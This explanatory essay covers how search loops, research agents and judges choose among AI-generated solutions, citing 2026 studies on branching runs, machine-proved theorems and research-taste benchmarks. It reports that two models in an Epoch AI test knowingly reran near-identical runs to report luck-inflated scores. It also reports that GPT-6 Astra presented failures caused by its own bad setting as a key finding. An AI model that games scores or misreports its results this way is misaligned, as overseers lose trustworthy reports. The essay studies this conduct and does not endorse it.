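In many search systems, a model proposes a candidate, a program scores it, and the results go into the prompt for the next attempt. This loop can get stuck if it keeps only the top scorer. Suppose candidate A scores 80 and small changes can raise it to 85, while candidate B scores 60 but small changes can raise it to 95. A search that drops B stops at 85. Keeping a varied pool, including candidates that are not currently the best, avoids this. But a system with a varied pool may also draw more samples, so a fair test of whether variety helps has to use the same model, scoring program and computing budget with and without it.

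In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) tested a related idea, under a fixed computing budget, on research agents, which are models that propose, test and revise solutions over a long run. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stalled at very different scores, and considerable extra computing did not close the gaps. The candidate solutions within a run also tended to do similar things. Papailiopoulos calls these regions of similar solutions *idea basins*.

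To move an agent off the approach it has settled into, the method periodically splits the run into parallel branches. Each branch keeps the files produced so far but starts with an empty conversation. After a fixed time, the agent continues from the branch with the highest score. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this beat a single run by 66.0% and the best of several independent runs by 44.4%. Both figures are relative gains in an average score rescaled by the lowest and highest values, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.65 would count as 44%.

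Fresh starts alone can't explain the method's gain over independent runs, because those also start with empty conversations. Unlike independent runs, the branches inherit earlier work, and the method selects a winner many times instead of once. The variety is also temporary, because only one branch continues after each selection. The result is good evidence for restarting and selecting repeatedly, but only indirect evidence for keeping a varied pool throughout.

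### New theorems from models with strong defaults

The most striking successes with a checker are in mathematics. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers that settled several famous problems, including the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which is about polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's *diameter* is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other. A cube has six faces, three dimensions and a diameter of three.

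Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, as it is for the cube. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a counterexample, but its diameter exceeded the limit by only 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether *any* polynomial in the two numbers could serve as a limit. They were divided on the answer, and most would not have bet either way. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial is enough, and the proof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

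Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, adds that the same release included a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns in large collections of sets. Kalai had run open group projects on both problems, in 2010 and in 2015–16. OpenAI also released a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of limits. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm needs does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

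So a tendency towards familiar answers does not stop models from finding new ones. A model has to produce a correct proof only once, and a checker can then identify it. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, 30,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one success, even if nearly all the others followed the same failed approach.

An answer can also be new to the world without being rare among the model's outputs. A model might prove a new theorem by taking its usual methods further than anyone had before, and produce much the same proof every time. That discovery would not show whether the model's rarer solutions are better.

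According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power the result took, what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the work. The proof could have come from one attempt or many, and the unusual idea, if there was one, could have come from a person's prompt. The results therefore offer no guidance on temperature, the number of samples or the wording of a request.

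### When the score is noisy

Most checkers are less reliable than Lean. If a score varies by chance, keeping the best result from repeated tests can make a useless idea look good. For example, if runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true score.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited this in a test by the research group Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave the models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new post-training technique. It compared the results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

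Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods available to it. Its technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gains after an adjustment for slower training. Both models reran nearly identical training runs and reported results inflated by luck. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would falsely raise their scores.

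Newer models did better but still fell short, although their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5.1 had a better solution among its candidates but rejected it because of its own test results.

This adds a third factor to the earlier calculation, because a candidate has to work well enough for people to see that it's better. If a model implements the better idea properly only half the time, the 24% chance becomes 12%. Models may fail more often with unfamiliar ideas, since their training data contains fewer examples of how to carry them out. Epoch's test compared models on only one technique, so it doesn't show how general the problem is.

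### When judgement does the choosing

No program can check which research plan or software design is best, so a person or a model has to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters were confident.

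Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, more than any other model. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77%. Guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

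Small differences in a judge's accuracy matter more when there are many candidates. In a knockout tournament of eight, the best candidate has to win three comparisons in a row. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the best candidate wins the tournament 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. If the judge is right 77% of the time, that rises to 46%. Real candidates are often closer in quality than the pairs in TASTE, which would lower both the 22% and the 46%.

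Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models' choices seemed to depend too much on how directly each one answered it. Choosing among solutions to one problem resembles this harder case.

The human scores are uncertain, since researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that this was too little to form a considered opinion. The commenter said Fable 5 also lacked the resources to form one, as it wrote few tokens and had no web search. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the scores reflect only what experts expected to work. Baig and colleagues also did not sort the proposals into common and rare ones. *TASTE* therefore gives reason to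 doubt a model's choice among research ideas, but it can't show whether models reject good ideas *because* they are unusual.

Other tests of research judgement have a similar limitation. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of human communities in both the ideas they proposed and the literature they cited. The comparison measures how well models anticipate the field, so an excellent proposal that no one else pursued would count against them.

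In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also mention broader analyses in which AI's judgement about experiments is now better than that of human experts, so the weakness may depend on the field and the kind of decision.

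Work that clearly lacks novelty can still be good. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports on a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. For example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs in its pilot experiment returned no answer, then presented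 these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In October, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement.

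Choosing among candidate solutions takes judgement when no program can do it. Epoch graded finished work against a list of requirements, so its tests don't show whether the models had other ideas or whether those ideas would have been better. The familiar approach is the right one for much ordinary work.

GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment suggests that a model could discard a good but rare solution because a badly chosen setting made it fail. If the model doesn't check whether the setting caused the failure, it may go back to its default solution.
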